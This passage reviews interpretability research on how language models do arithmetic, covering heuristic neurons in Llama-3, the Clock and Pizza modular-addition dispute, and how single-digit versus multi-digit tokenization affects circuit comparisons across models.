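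The mechanism also accounts for some errors. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model solved with 50 that it did not. The unsolved problems had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics did not cause the errors. But together those neurons raised the correct answer's logit slightly less than they did in the solved problems.

These neurons may be more related than the word "bag" suggests. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, suggest that some may be fragments of circuits that each control one digit of the answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found another kind of order in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing 28 neurons in layer 18 cut the model's accuracy on additions from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other MLP neurons in that layer left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups whose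 activity repeats at intervals of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases. Together, the neurons in a group represent the sum's remainder when divided by that interval.

The same neurons help the model work out which month is six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of its activations into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered with the sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Later layers can turn the sum into either a number or a month, so it is not yet tied to particular output tokens. A model that tokenizes each digit separately could in principle have a similar middle stage, with later layers converting the result into one digit at a time. Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism may not exist outside Llama-3.1-8B.

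*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes a similar division of labour for GPT-J, an older model from EleutherAI. MLPs 14 to 18 construct a representation of the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into token scores.

The example neurons that Nikankin and colleagues print are fairly consistent with a two-stage calculation. Those from layer 16 mostly promote numbers with no obvious relation to the answer, while those from layers 29 to 31 mostly promote numbers that fit their heuristic, such as values around 254 or multiples of 13. If the calculation has two stages, the later one is more likely to depend on which number tokens exist.

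### Three more multi-digit models

Nikankin and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. All three models had the same general structure, in which a few attention heads bring the operands to the last position, the answer becomes readable there around the middle layers, and a small share of neurons is enough to produce it. Removing the neurons that apply to a problem again hurt performance more than removing others.

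The models differ greatly in how well they calculate:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores of the two weaker models are less impressive than they look, because half of the division problems have the answer 0. The low scores also limit the replication, because the circuit analysis uses only problems that a model solves. For Pythia, it covers 4% of subtractions and does not show what happens in the other 96%.

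Nikankin and colleagues tested published copies of Pythia from throughout its training and found no sign that heuristics replace an earlier method. From the earliest copy that did arithmetic reasonably well (step 23,000 of 143,000) onward, removing 25 applicable neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero. On average over the earlier copies, 79% of the heuristics' contribution came from neurons that still had the same heuristic at the end of training.

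All four models use multi-digit tokenization, so their agreement is not evidence about single-digit models. The largest single-token number is 520 for Pythia and GPT-J and about 1,000 for the Llama models, and every operand and answer in the study stays within these limits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge the restriction. They point out that the reliable methods people use depend on separating a number into digits, so the same analysis might lead to different conclusions for a model whose tokenizer already does that.

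### The same sum in words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested whether the heuristic neurons depend on how a problem is phrased in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026). They gave Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama-3.2 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Phrasing affected performance, with Llama-3-8B solving 75% of multiplications in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in word problems.

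For each form, they selected the most important neurons in the later layers and looked for those common to all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness nearly reached its maximum when they kept only the shared neurons from the top 100 to 500 per layer. They left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the shared neurons are not a complete circuit.

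Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that a model solved in one form but not in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected over 97% of the additions and subtractions. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They infer that the model fails because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because it uses a different circuit for each form. But these neurons write the answer, and their copied activations come from a run that had already reached the right one. The transfer could therefore correct the output even if the original error arose earlier, for instance when attention heads fetched the operands. The experiment supports the claim that the same neurons produce the answer in all three forms more strongly than it supports the explanation of why the model fails.

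The shared neurons do not always keep the same role. In Llama-3-8B, 54% of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same heuristic types in all three forms, and the average over the four operations was 31%. Both figures are well above chance, and partial agreement was much more common than exact agreement.

Naganna and colleagues chose these models because they encode each number from 0 to 999 as a single token, and constructed every prompt so that the answer is also one token. Their results extend the Llama-3 findings to other ways of phrasing a problem, but their experiments did not vary how numbers are tokenized, and neither did the reworded war and price prompts for GPT-2.

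### 226 − 68 in single digits

The following account of what a single-digit model would need for the same problem is derived from the arithmetic, not from experiments.

Such a model reads seven tokens, 2 · 2 · 6 · − · 6 · 8 · =, and writes the answer in three forward passes:

| Pass | Digit written | How the digits determine it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 in the hundreds place, minus 1 because 26 is less than 68 |
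| Second | 5 | 12 − 6 in the tens place, minus 1 because 6 is less than 8 |
| Third | 8 | 16 − 8 in the units place |

The first pass contains a greater-than problem. When the model subtracts a two-digit number from 226, the answer starts with 2 if that number is at most 26 and with 1 otherwise. The number's units digit therefore affects the first pass only if its tens digit is 2. If the number is 68, the 6 is enough to determine that the answer starts with 1.

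When each digit is its own token, the operands are harder to read than in Llama-3. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the 6 is the first position that can hold all of 226. A neuron for "above 100" cannot simply respond to one token, as it does in Llama-3's first MLP. Detecting that the second operand ends in 8 is still easy, because that depends on only one token. The model must also move information to the equals sign from five digits instead of two operands, which could take more heads or an earlier step that combines the digits.

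At the output, the heuristics would have to differ by pass. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 can promote 1 in the first pass. In the second, the range narrows the tens digit to 5, 6 or 7, or 8 if the result is exactly 180. In the third, the range hardly helps because it contains numbers ending in every digit. One neuron could not directly promote each of these digits at the right time, since its value is fixed. The model would need separate neurons for the first two passes, or later layers that interpret the range differently in each.

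For modulo neurons the order is reversed. Knowing that the result is even doesn't narrow down its first two digits, but it halves the options for the last one. If the result also has a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, its last digit must be 8.

This works only if the divisor shares a factor with 10. In the Llama-3 study, the divisors 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 15 do, but 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 do not. Multiples of 13, for example, can end in any digit. Llama-3 has a neuron that promotes the tokens 585, 936 and 546, all multiples of 13, but promoting a fixed set of single digits could not have the same effect. Digit patterns would carry over most easily. A template for the tens place would become useful in the second pass, and one for the units place in the third.

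This leads to a prediction for models such as Gemma 2 and Qwen. Removing neurons that respond to ranges of the result should mainly affect the early digits of the answer, and removing neurons that respond to its remainder on division by 2 or 5 should mainly affect the last digit. Direct heuristics for remainders on division by 7 or 13 should be rare or absent. The prediction would be wrong if neurons for even results affected the first digit as strongly as range neurons do.

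A test would need problems like 226 − 68, in which the units digits cannot change the first digit of the answer. It would also have to measure effects on the digit being written, because a probe could find the 8 during the first pass even if the 8 plays no part in choosing the 1. The model might calculate the 8 at the equals sign and retrieve it two passes later.

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), a later study with the same lead author, covers part of the first pass. The researchers looked for arithmetic circuits in Qwen2-VL, Mistral AI's Pixtral and Gemma 3, which all accept both text and images and tokenize numbers one digit at a time. For problems in text, circuits with 1% to 6% of the models' components reached a faithfulness of 81% to 86%, so small arithmetic circuits also exist in single-digit models. But the researchers, who wanted to compare circuits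 for text with circuits for images, measured the effect of patching only on the first digit of the answer, using pairs of problems whose answers begin with different digits. Their results therefore don't show how the models produce the last digit.

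## What agreement between models can show

The four models in which Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics all use multi-digit tokenization. The similarity between the models could mean that language models in general do arithmetic this way, or only that models with tokens for multi-digit numbers do. Which conclusion it supports depends on what two models must share to count as having the same mechanism, and on how likely the similarity would be under each explanation.

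### Five ways for two circuits to match

Researchers often report a circuit as a list of components, such as the seven heads and four MLPs in GPT-2 small. Such a list is no use for another model. Nothing distinguishes the heads within a layer before training, so two networks with the same architecture and the same training data can end up with the same job in different heads. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what could match instead and proposes five axes of correspondence. Both arithmetic mechanisms can be described on all five:

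| Axis | What two models would share | Greater-than circuit | Arithmetic heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Heads copy the start year and MLPs favour later years | Neurons respond to numerical patterns and promote matching answers |
| Positional | Layers at a similar depth | In GPT-2, heads in layers 5 to 9 and MLPs in layers 8 to 11, out of 12 layers | In Llama-3-8B, the answer becomes readable at layer 16 of 32 |
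| Developmental | A similar moment in training | In Pythia, soon after 2 billion tokens | In Pythia-6.9B, by about 48 billion tokens |
| Relational | Connections between components | Heads feed four MLPs, and MLP 8 acts mainly through the later ones | Three heads supply the operands and the operator to later MLPs |
| Configurational | Geometry of weights or activations | Start years lie along a curve from early to late | In Llama-3.1-8B, the activity of some neurons repeats as the sum increases |

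Trott holds that two circuits must at least share a function to count as the same, and that a match on other axes adds confidence. To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers have to define that function without mentioning number tokens, for instance as raising the probability of later years.

Trott uses "position" to mean a component's layer. Tokenization more obviously affects where in the text the model does the computation. Llama-3 computes 158 at the equals sign. A single-digit model computes the 1 there, the 5 at the position of the 1, and the 8 at the position of the 5. Both models compute the answer at the last position, but in the single-digit model the last position is different for each of the three digits.

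The dates on the developmental axis come from Pythia because EleutherAI, unlike most developers, published copies of its models from throughout their training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that Pythia models of different sizes learned the greater-than task at about the same time. The 48 billion tokens for arithmetic are Pythia-6.9B's first 23,000 training steps, at 2.1 million tokens each. Trott recommends Pythia and OLMo 2 for this kind of research, but both use multi-digit tokenization, so neither can serve as the single-digit model in a comparison.

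On the relational axis, attention heads could feed MLPs in every forward pass of a single-digit model, as they do in GPT-2's only pass. But the single-digit model would also need a connection from the digits it has already written, to check whether the tens digits are equal.

Configurations are hard to compare even between models with the same tokenizer. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) examined nine copies of Pythia-70m that EleutherAI trained from different random starting points. A description of the activations fitted to one copy failed on the others, and in most layers it did worse than guessing the average activation. Rotating one copy's activations to line up with another's largely solved the problem, and the rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. The direction that represents "late in the century" in one model therefore can't be used to predict the direction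 in another. Shapes are a better basis for comparison because years that lie in order along a curve stay in order under any rotation.

### Three levels of claim

A claim that a mechanism carries over between models can be stronger or weaker. A claim about particular heads or neurons makes sense only for copies of one model. A claim about the algorithm specifies the steps and intermediate quantities in enough detail to predict the effect of an intervention. An example is the claim that neurons for result ranges and neurons for remainders make contributions to an answer that add together. The weakest claims describe only the broad division of labour, for instance that attention heads fetch the operands and MLPs calculate.

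The attention half of that division of labour must hold in any transformer that adds two numbers correctly, because only attention heads can move information between positions to bring the operands together. Finding such heads in Gemma 2 would therefore tell us almost nothing about its arithmetic. The finding that the MLPs do the calculating is informative, because attention can also combine numbers and, according to one well-known account, does so in a small network.

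Tokenization matters most at the level of the algorithm. A model that reads numbers one digit at a time could use most of Llama-3's algorithm, applying the same kinds of heuristic to each digit in turn. It could also do something quite different, such as computing each digit separately from the digits in higher and lower places.

### What each new model adds

The argument from the four models to language models in general has these steps:

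1. Llama-3-8B solves arithmetic problems with a bag of heuristics.
2. So do Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.
3. If the mechanism came from some peculiarity of Llama-3-8B, at least one of the other three would probably lack it.
4. Language models in general therefore probably have it.

The knockout experiments support the first step well. Support for the second step is uneven, since Pythia solves only 4% of subtractions. The third step is reasonable. But the conclusion follows only if the four models have nothing else in common that could produce the mechanism, and they all have tokens for multi-digit numbers, which could produce it.

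Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let U be the hypothesis that the mechanism forms whatever the tokenization, and T the hypothesis that it forms only in multi-digit models. For any result,

odds of U to T afterwards = odds beforehand × P(result if U) / P(result if T)

Suppose U and T are equally likely at first. The probabilities in the middle columns below are invented for illustration.

| Result | Probability if U | Probability if T | Chance of U afterwards |
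|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism found in another multi-digit model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Mechanism found in a single-digit model | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Mechanism not found in a single-digit model | 0.1 | 0.8 | 11% |

In the first row, the ratio is 1, so the odds don't change, and testing ten more multi-digit models wouldn't change them either. In the second row, the odds become 0.9 to 0.2, a probability of 82%, so testing one model of that kind tells us more than testing any number of multi-digit models.

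The 0.2 allows for a false match, since a single-digit model may have something that only resembles the mechanism. The right figure depends on how specific the claim is. If we test only whether heads fetch the operands and MLPs calculate, a single-digit model might well pass even if T is true. If the probability of a pass is 0.95 under U and 0.8 under T, a positive result raises the chance of U from 50% to only 54%.

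The three replications were still worth doing, because they count against a third hypothesis, that the mechanism is a quirk of Llama-3-8B. If all three hypotheses start with the same probability, and a quirk has a 0.2 chance of appearing in each further model, one replication leaves U and T at about 45% each and the quirk at about 9%. After three, the quirk is below 1%, and U and T are each at almost 50%. Replications of this kind make universality more likely, but they cannot raise it above 50%. The calculation also overstates the evidence, because it treats the models as independent. Both Llama models come from Meta and have the same tokenizer, and the other two models both come from EleutherAI.

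A negative result in a model with single-digit tokens is harder to interpret than a positive one. Gemma 2 differs from Llama-3 in its training data and architecture as well as its tokenizer, and any of these could change the circuit. If these differences raise the probability of a negative result under U from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability of U after a negative result is 27% instead of 11%. Experiments that change only the tokenization avoid this ambiguity.

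### How single-digit models drop out of the sample

Like Nikankin and colleagues, researchers who study arithmetic circuits usually keep only problems whose operands and answers are single tokens, so that the whole calculation takes place in one forward pass. This restriction is reasonable because, when an answer has several tokens, a component might affect the answer by calculating it or by keeping track of which digit comes next, and it would be hard to tell which from the experiment.

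Keeping only problems whose numbers are each a single token also limits which models can be studied. If a model has multi-digit tokens, this rule removes problems with large numbers, but if a model tokenizes each digit separately, it removes every problem that contains a number above 9.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, for example, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested a method for finding circuits on three models and four tasks but ran the arithmetic task only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They explain that the tokenizers of the other two models, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, do not represent most two- and three-digit numbers as single tokens. Leaving out GPT-2 lost little, since it solved none of the additions. Qwen did poorly in four of the five phrasings tested relative to its best one, but in that one it solved 85% of the additions, so it could have been included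 there if ability were the only requirement.

Rai and colleagues took the single-token rule from earlier circuit studies, including the heuristics study. Each of these choices was sensible on its own, but together they mean that the models studied agree partly because researchers excluded the ones that might differ. Trott argues more broadly that the models available to researchers are not a representative sample of possible models to begin with, because they were built for commercial or research purposes.

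Outside circuit research, the usual problem is that researchers compare models with different tokenization schemes without mentioning the difference. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) surveyed papers on numeric reasoning from four major computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. They searched for titles with words such as "math" or "arithmetic", removed off-topic papers, and checked the remaining 120 for any statement of how the models split numbers.

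| What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|
| States how its models tokenize numbers | 11 |
| Compares single-digit and multi-digit models without saying so | 83 |
| Uses models of only one kind without saying so | 20 |
| Uses at least one model whose tokenizer is not public | 6 |

Three of the 11 papers in the first row compare models with different tokenization schemes and discuss what the difference means for the comparison. They are the only ones of the 86 papers that address the issue.

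Most of the 120 papers propose benchmarks, datasets or training methods, so we cannot tell from the survey how often circuit studies leave out single-digit models. It does suggest that few people working on numeric reasoning consider that tokenization could affect their conclusions. Baeumel and her co-authors do not claim that tokenization changed the result in all 83 cases. The effect may be negligible in some, but readers cannot judge this without knowing the tokenization.

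The survey also lists the tokenization schemes of common models. Phi-3 uses single-digit tokens but Phi-4 uses multi-digit ones, and DeepSeek-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1 differ in the same way. A researcher who replaces a model with its successor may therefore change the tokenization without noticing. Baeumel and colleagues recommend that researchers report the scheme as routinely as the number of parameters, and qualify claims about internal mechanisms with the tokenization scheme in mind. They base the second recommendation on their own training experiment, in which the tokenization of the answer affected what the models represented internally.

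### Variation with the tokenizer held fixed

If a researcher found that Gemma 2's circuit differed from Llama-3's, they would need to know how much circuits differ between models with the same tokenizer before attributing the difference to the tokenizer.

The best-known case is a dispute about small networks trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock face. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59, with a separate learned vector for each number. One network used ordinary transformer attention. The other used constant attention, so it combined the two inputs with equal weight. Both networks placed the numbers around a circle, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks added them differently.

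The ordinary network appeared to add angles, the method that Chughtai and colleagues had studied and that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Adding angles requires multiplication, which attention can perform. The network with constant attention appeared to use a different method, called the Pizza, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers.

On an ordinary 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies on the line from the centre through 2. So does the point halfway between 12 and 4, and both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ.

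With *w* = 2π*k*/59 for some frequency *k*, the two methods give a candidate answer *c* these scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula depends on *a* − *b* and is close to zero when the inputs are nearly opposite each other. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in the network with constant attention. When they left that network only one of its circles, it solved 33% of problems. It solved 91% with three circles, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

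This looked like a clear counterexample to universality, since a modest change in architecture had produced a different algorithm from the same data. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute it. They downloaded the two original networks and, instead of interpreting neurons one by one, grouped all the neurons with the same frequency *f*. Before its activation function is applied, each neuron in the first MLP layer receives approximately

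cos(2π*fa*/59 + φ) + cos(2π*fb*/59 + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts that differ between neurons. The sum contains one wave for each input and no product of the two. If φ equals ψ in every neuron, the group as a whole represents only the sum of two points on a circle, which is the midpoint from the Pizza method apart from a factor of two. If the shifts are independent, the group keeps the two points separate, and the possible inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Both networks turned out to have the Pizza geometry. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in each.

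Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, add that Clock-like products of the two inputs also appear in both networks, but at a later stage. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the common algorithm. Each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals. For example, if one group in the Pizza network is active at some number, it is also active about four above and four below it. Several groups with different intervals together narrow the answer to one number, much as the modulo heuristics do in Llama-3.

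Researchers on both sides examined the same trained networks but described them at different levels. The two networks differ in how strongly their final scores depend on *a* − *b*, and the question is whether that difference amounts to another algorithm. A comparison of Llama-3 and Gemma 2 could raise the same problem. To avoid it, researchers would have to define in advance what counts as a different algorithm.

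The reanalysis also includes a network that received its two input vectors side by side instead of added together. This network had the torus geometry, which shows that the way operands enter a network can affect how the network represents them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, however, regard the disc as a flattened torus and count both as one family. The case also doesn't test tokenization, because both inputs were still whole numbers.

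### Variation within real language models

The Pythia models share a tokenizer and were trained on the same data in the same order, which makes them a good baseline for language models. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine random starting points for each size. These heads appeared at around 1,000 training steps in nearly every run, slightly earlier in larger models. Their location was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Trott measured only what the heads attend to, not what they contribute to the output, so the result is more about when and where they form than about what they do.

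Tigges and colleagues followed circuits for four tasks, including greater-than, through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual attention heads began performing a function and later stopped, while performance on the task stayed the same. The overall algorithm was stable over training and similar across model sizes, but they showed this mainly for a task other than greater-than, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

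For the greater-than task, they confirmed that Pythia uses some of the expected types of head, such as successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence (12 after 11, or Friday after Thursday). They did not trace the MLPs in the same way, and note that what MLPs do in general is poorly understood. In GPT-2, the MLPs do the comparing. So even among models that share a tokenizer, the evidence that greater-than circuits agree is stronger for the heads that feed the MLPs than for the comparison itself.

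Circuits can also look different when the computation is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and should answer D. They varied only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, three for each model and condition. The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and had different connections.

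The differences between the circuits had little effect. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches under the same condition returned different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests found two mechanisms in these models.

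Makou and colleagues did not study arithmetic, and their word list excluded digits. Their search also did not distinguish between token positions, so it could not have found a mechanism that differs between positions, which is where models with single-digit and multi-digit tokens should differ most. Their work still implies that a difference between the circuits of two models means little unless it is larger than the difference between the circuits that two searches find in one model. Their main test cannot be used to compare Llama-3 with Gemma 2, because a connection in one has no counterpart in the other that a researcher could swap in.

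Other changes to a task do alter the computation. Rai and colleagues rewrote each task in several ways and tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. Of 136 pairs of versions, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. Arithmetic was among the more stable tasks. Its five pairs varied the wording or added a third operand, and circuits transferred in both directions for three of them and in only one direction for two.

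Rai and colleagues also found that a single circuit can contain two mechanisms. They searched for one circuit on a mix of additions and questions about which object is in which box. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the boxes, although the circuit for additions alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. Researchers who study single-digit models by pooling all the digits of the answer could likewise find one faithful circuit that combines three different ones, for the hundreds, tens and units.

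Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found that addition circuits vary considerably within Gemma-2-2b, a model that tokenizes each digit separately. Sun gave the model additions with operands of one to eight digits, which made 64 combinations of lengths, and ranked the model's connections by how much they mattered for each combination. Sun then grouped combinations whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 and found about five families: operands of equal length, a longer first operand, a longer second operand, lengths that differed by one, and a single-digit second operand. With a threshold of 0.4, all 64 combinations formed one family, so the model seems to reuse some components throughout.

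Gemma's accuracy on addition depended on the order of the operands, sometimes changing by more than 20 percentage points when the longer number came second instead of first. Sun takes this as a sign that the model has not fully learned that addition is commutative. Tokenization may also contribute, because a longer operand takes up more tokens in Gemma and shifts everything after it, whereas Llama-3 encodes any operand of up to three digits as one token. Sun did not test a model with multi-digit tokens, so the cause remains open. Either way, a comparison of Gemma and Llama-3 should give both models operands of the same lengths. Otherwise, one of Gemma's own families could be mistaken for an effect of its tokenizer.

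### Studies that claim only one model

Trott considers the objection that none of this is a problem for the original studies, since a paper about GPT-2 can be entirely right about GPT-2 without covering Gemma. In terms borrowed from psychology, interpretability may be idiographic (describing individual cases) rather than nomothetic (looking for general laws). Trott replies that the field's stated aims are general, as in the hope for a periodic table of features.

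The objection is fair to Hanna and colleagues, whose title names GPT-2, but it fits the heuristics study less well. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not hold for single-digit models, but their full title says that "language models" solve math with a bag of heuristics. Later papers repeat the general version. Rai and colleagues cite the study as showing how language models solve arithmetic, and Sun cites both case studies for a statement about the numerical abilities of language models. Neither mentions tokenization at that point, so their readers don't learn of the restriction in the original paper.

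Trott also discusses the possibility that automated methods will make generalization unnecessary. If a program could find the circuit in any new model within minutes, nobody would need to infer it from an old one. But such a program still needs a task, and the usual arithmetic task follows the single-token rule. The method that Rai and colleagues tested is largely automatic, but they ran it on arithmetic only in Llama-3.1.

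## Addition compared in multi-digit and single-digit models

Tanja Baeumel of the German Research Center for AI led two studies in 2025 that examine how both multi-digit and single-digit models add internally. In the first, *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues searched for what they call digit-position circuits, which are groups of MLP neurons that each control one digit of the answer. Llama-3 8B, Llama-3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which all write a three-digit answer as one token, have separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. Gemma 2 9B, the only single-digit model in the study, has a dominant circuit for the digit it is about to write, a short-lived one for the next digit, and none for the units. All four models solved at least 98.5% of the additions and subtractions, so an inability to add does not explain the difference.

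### Finding the neurons for one digit

To solve 347 + 231, a model can add 7 and 1 in the units place, 4 and 3 in the tens place, and 3 and 2 in the hundreds place. A neuron that helps produce the units digit should activate similarly on 217 + 651, which has the same units digits, and differently on most other problems.

The Fisher score measures how well a neuron fits this description. For each digit position, Baeumel and colleagues sorted the problems into classes by the pair of digits in that position. They then calculated for each neuron

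F = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c²

Here n_c is the number of problems in class *c*, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on them, and μ is its mean activation over all problems. A score near 0 means the digits in this position hardly affect the neuron. At a score of 1, they account for half of the variation in its activation. All neurons that score above a threshold form the circuit for that position. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0, all far above the score of about 0.06 that an unrelated neuron would get by chance.

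A high score doesn't show that a neuron performs addition. The method would also select a neuron that responds only to a 7 in the units place of the first operand, because its activation varies with the units digits.

The problems all had three-digit operands and results, and none involved a carry. Without carries, each digit of the answer depends on just two digits of the operands, which makes the task easier to split by digit position than ordinary addition. Only 34% of additions with three-digit operands and a three-digit sum have no carry.

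Baeumel and colleagues searched only the layers after information about the operands has reached the equals sign. In Llama-3 8B, information about the second operand arrives in layer 15 and information about the first in layer 16. Nikankin and colleagues found the heads that copy this information in the same layers.

### Swapping one digit of the answer

The researchers tested the circuits by copying one circuit's activations from one problem into another. When they copied the units circuit's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578, the model output 573, which combines the 57 from 578 with the 3 from 773.

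They repeated this on 200 pairs of problems. The two problems in a pair shared an operand, and the other operand differed in every digit. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model's answer changed from the original to exactly the intended mixture of digits:

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
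| Llama-3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These results are best cases, since the researchers report each circuit at the threshold that worked best. Even so, a model would rarely produce the intended number by chance. For addition in Llama-3 8B, swapping the hundreds circuit raised the average probability of the intended answer from 0.2% to 46%.

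The circuits do not separate the digits completely. When the researchers swapped the units circuit for addition in Llama-3 8B, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability, but the intended answer gained only 31. Another 11 points went to the answer with both the tens and units digits from the other problem, and about 30 went to numbers that were not a mixture of the two answers. In OLMo 2, the same swap often changed the hundreds digit instead, and answers with that change gained 11 points.

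Llama-3 70B has the lowest flip rates, but its circuits may be the most specific. The swaps lowered the probability of its original answer less, but in every case the intended answer gained at least 60% of the probability that the original lost. In Llama-3 8B, that share was between 26% and 59%.

Since the data contained no carries, these results don't show how the circuits handle them. Baeumel and colleagues tested this in Llama-3 8B by copying the units circuit from 347 + 415, where 7 and 5 make 12, into 347 + 231. The answer should become 572 if the circuit contains only the digit, and 582 if it also contains the carry. Answers without the carry gained the most probability, and answers with it gained much less. Similarly, copying the tens circuit from 347 + 482 raised the probability of 528 more than that of 628.

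The researchers conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry, but their selection method made this outcome likely. They scored neurons on data without carries, so a neuron that responds only to carries could not have scored highly enough to join a circuit.

### Why the circuits are so large

In Llama-3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in each relevant layer belong to one of the three addition circuits, far more than the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues found sufficient. Part of the difference comes from selecting neurons by Fisher score, which includes every neuron that varies with the digits, even if the model can add without it.

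The two studies also appear to count different things. *The Lookahead Limitation*, the second of the 2025 studies, by Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, reuses the Gemma circuits and gives the relevant size of each layer as 3,584. That is the length of the vector that each MLP in Gemma 2 9B adds to the residual stream, whereas the MLP itself has 14,336 neurons. The five example Llama-3 neurons in *Modular Arithmetic* all have indices below 4,096, the corresponding vector length in Llama-3 8B. A "neuron" in these studies therefore seems to be one entry of the MLP's output, to which all of the layer's actual neurons contribute.

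This means nobody can look up a heuristic neuron from the earlier study and check which digit circuit it belongs to. The swaps still show that different parts of the output affect different digits.

### Gemma 2 9B has no units circuit at the equals sign

Baeumel and colleagues examined Gemma's first forward pass, which generates the 5 in 578. Information about the operands reaches the equals sign at layer 28 of 42. From that layer to the last, 70% to 90% of the neurons respond to the hundreds digits. The tens circuit is also large in layers 28 to 31 but then shrinks sharply. No neuron reached the threshold for the units digits.

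Swapping the hundreds circuit raised the probability of the other problem's first digit by about 90 percentage points. Baeumel and colleagues call this test somewhat trivial because the swap replaces most of the MLPs' output.

In the second study, Baeumel and colleagues tested what the short-lived tens circuit does by copying it from problems like 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens digits produce a carry, into problems like 347 + 231 = 578, where they don't. On average, the probability of the original first digit (here 5) fell by 50 percentage points, and that of the next higher digit (6) rose by 49. The swap added a carry rather than importing the other problem's hundreds digit, since neither answer starts with a 6.

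In the carry test on the same example, Llama-3 8B's tens circuit mainly changes the tens digit and leaves the hundreds digit unchanged. Gemma's tens circuit instead changes the hundreds digit in the first pass, because Gemma does not write the tens digit until later. Both circuits respond to the operands' tens digits, but they have different functions, so they do not meet Trott's minimum requirement for counting as the same circuit.

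This helps reconcile two summaries that seem to conflict. According to the abstract of *Modular Arithmetic*, digit-position circuits exist regardless of tokenization. In 2026, Baeumel and colleagues described the same results as showing three circuits in multi-digit models but only one in single-digit models. Based on a controlled experiment, they attribute this difference to the tokens a model writes.

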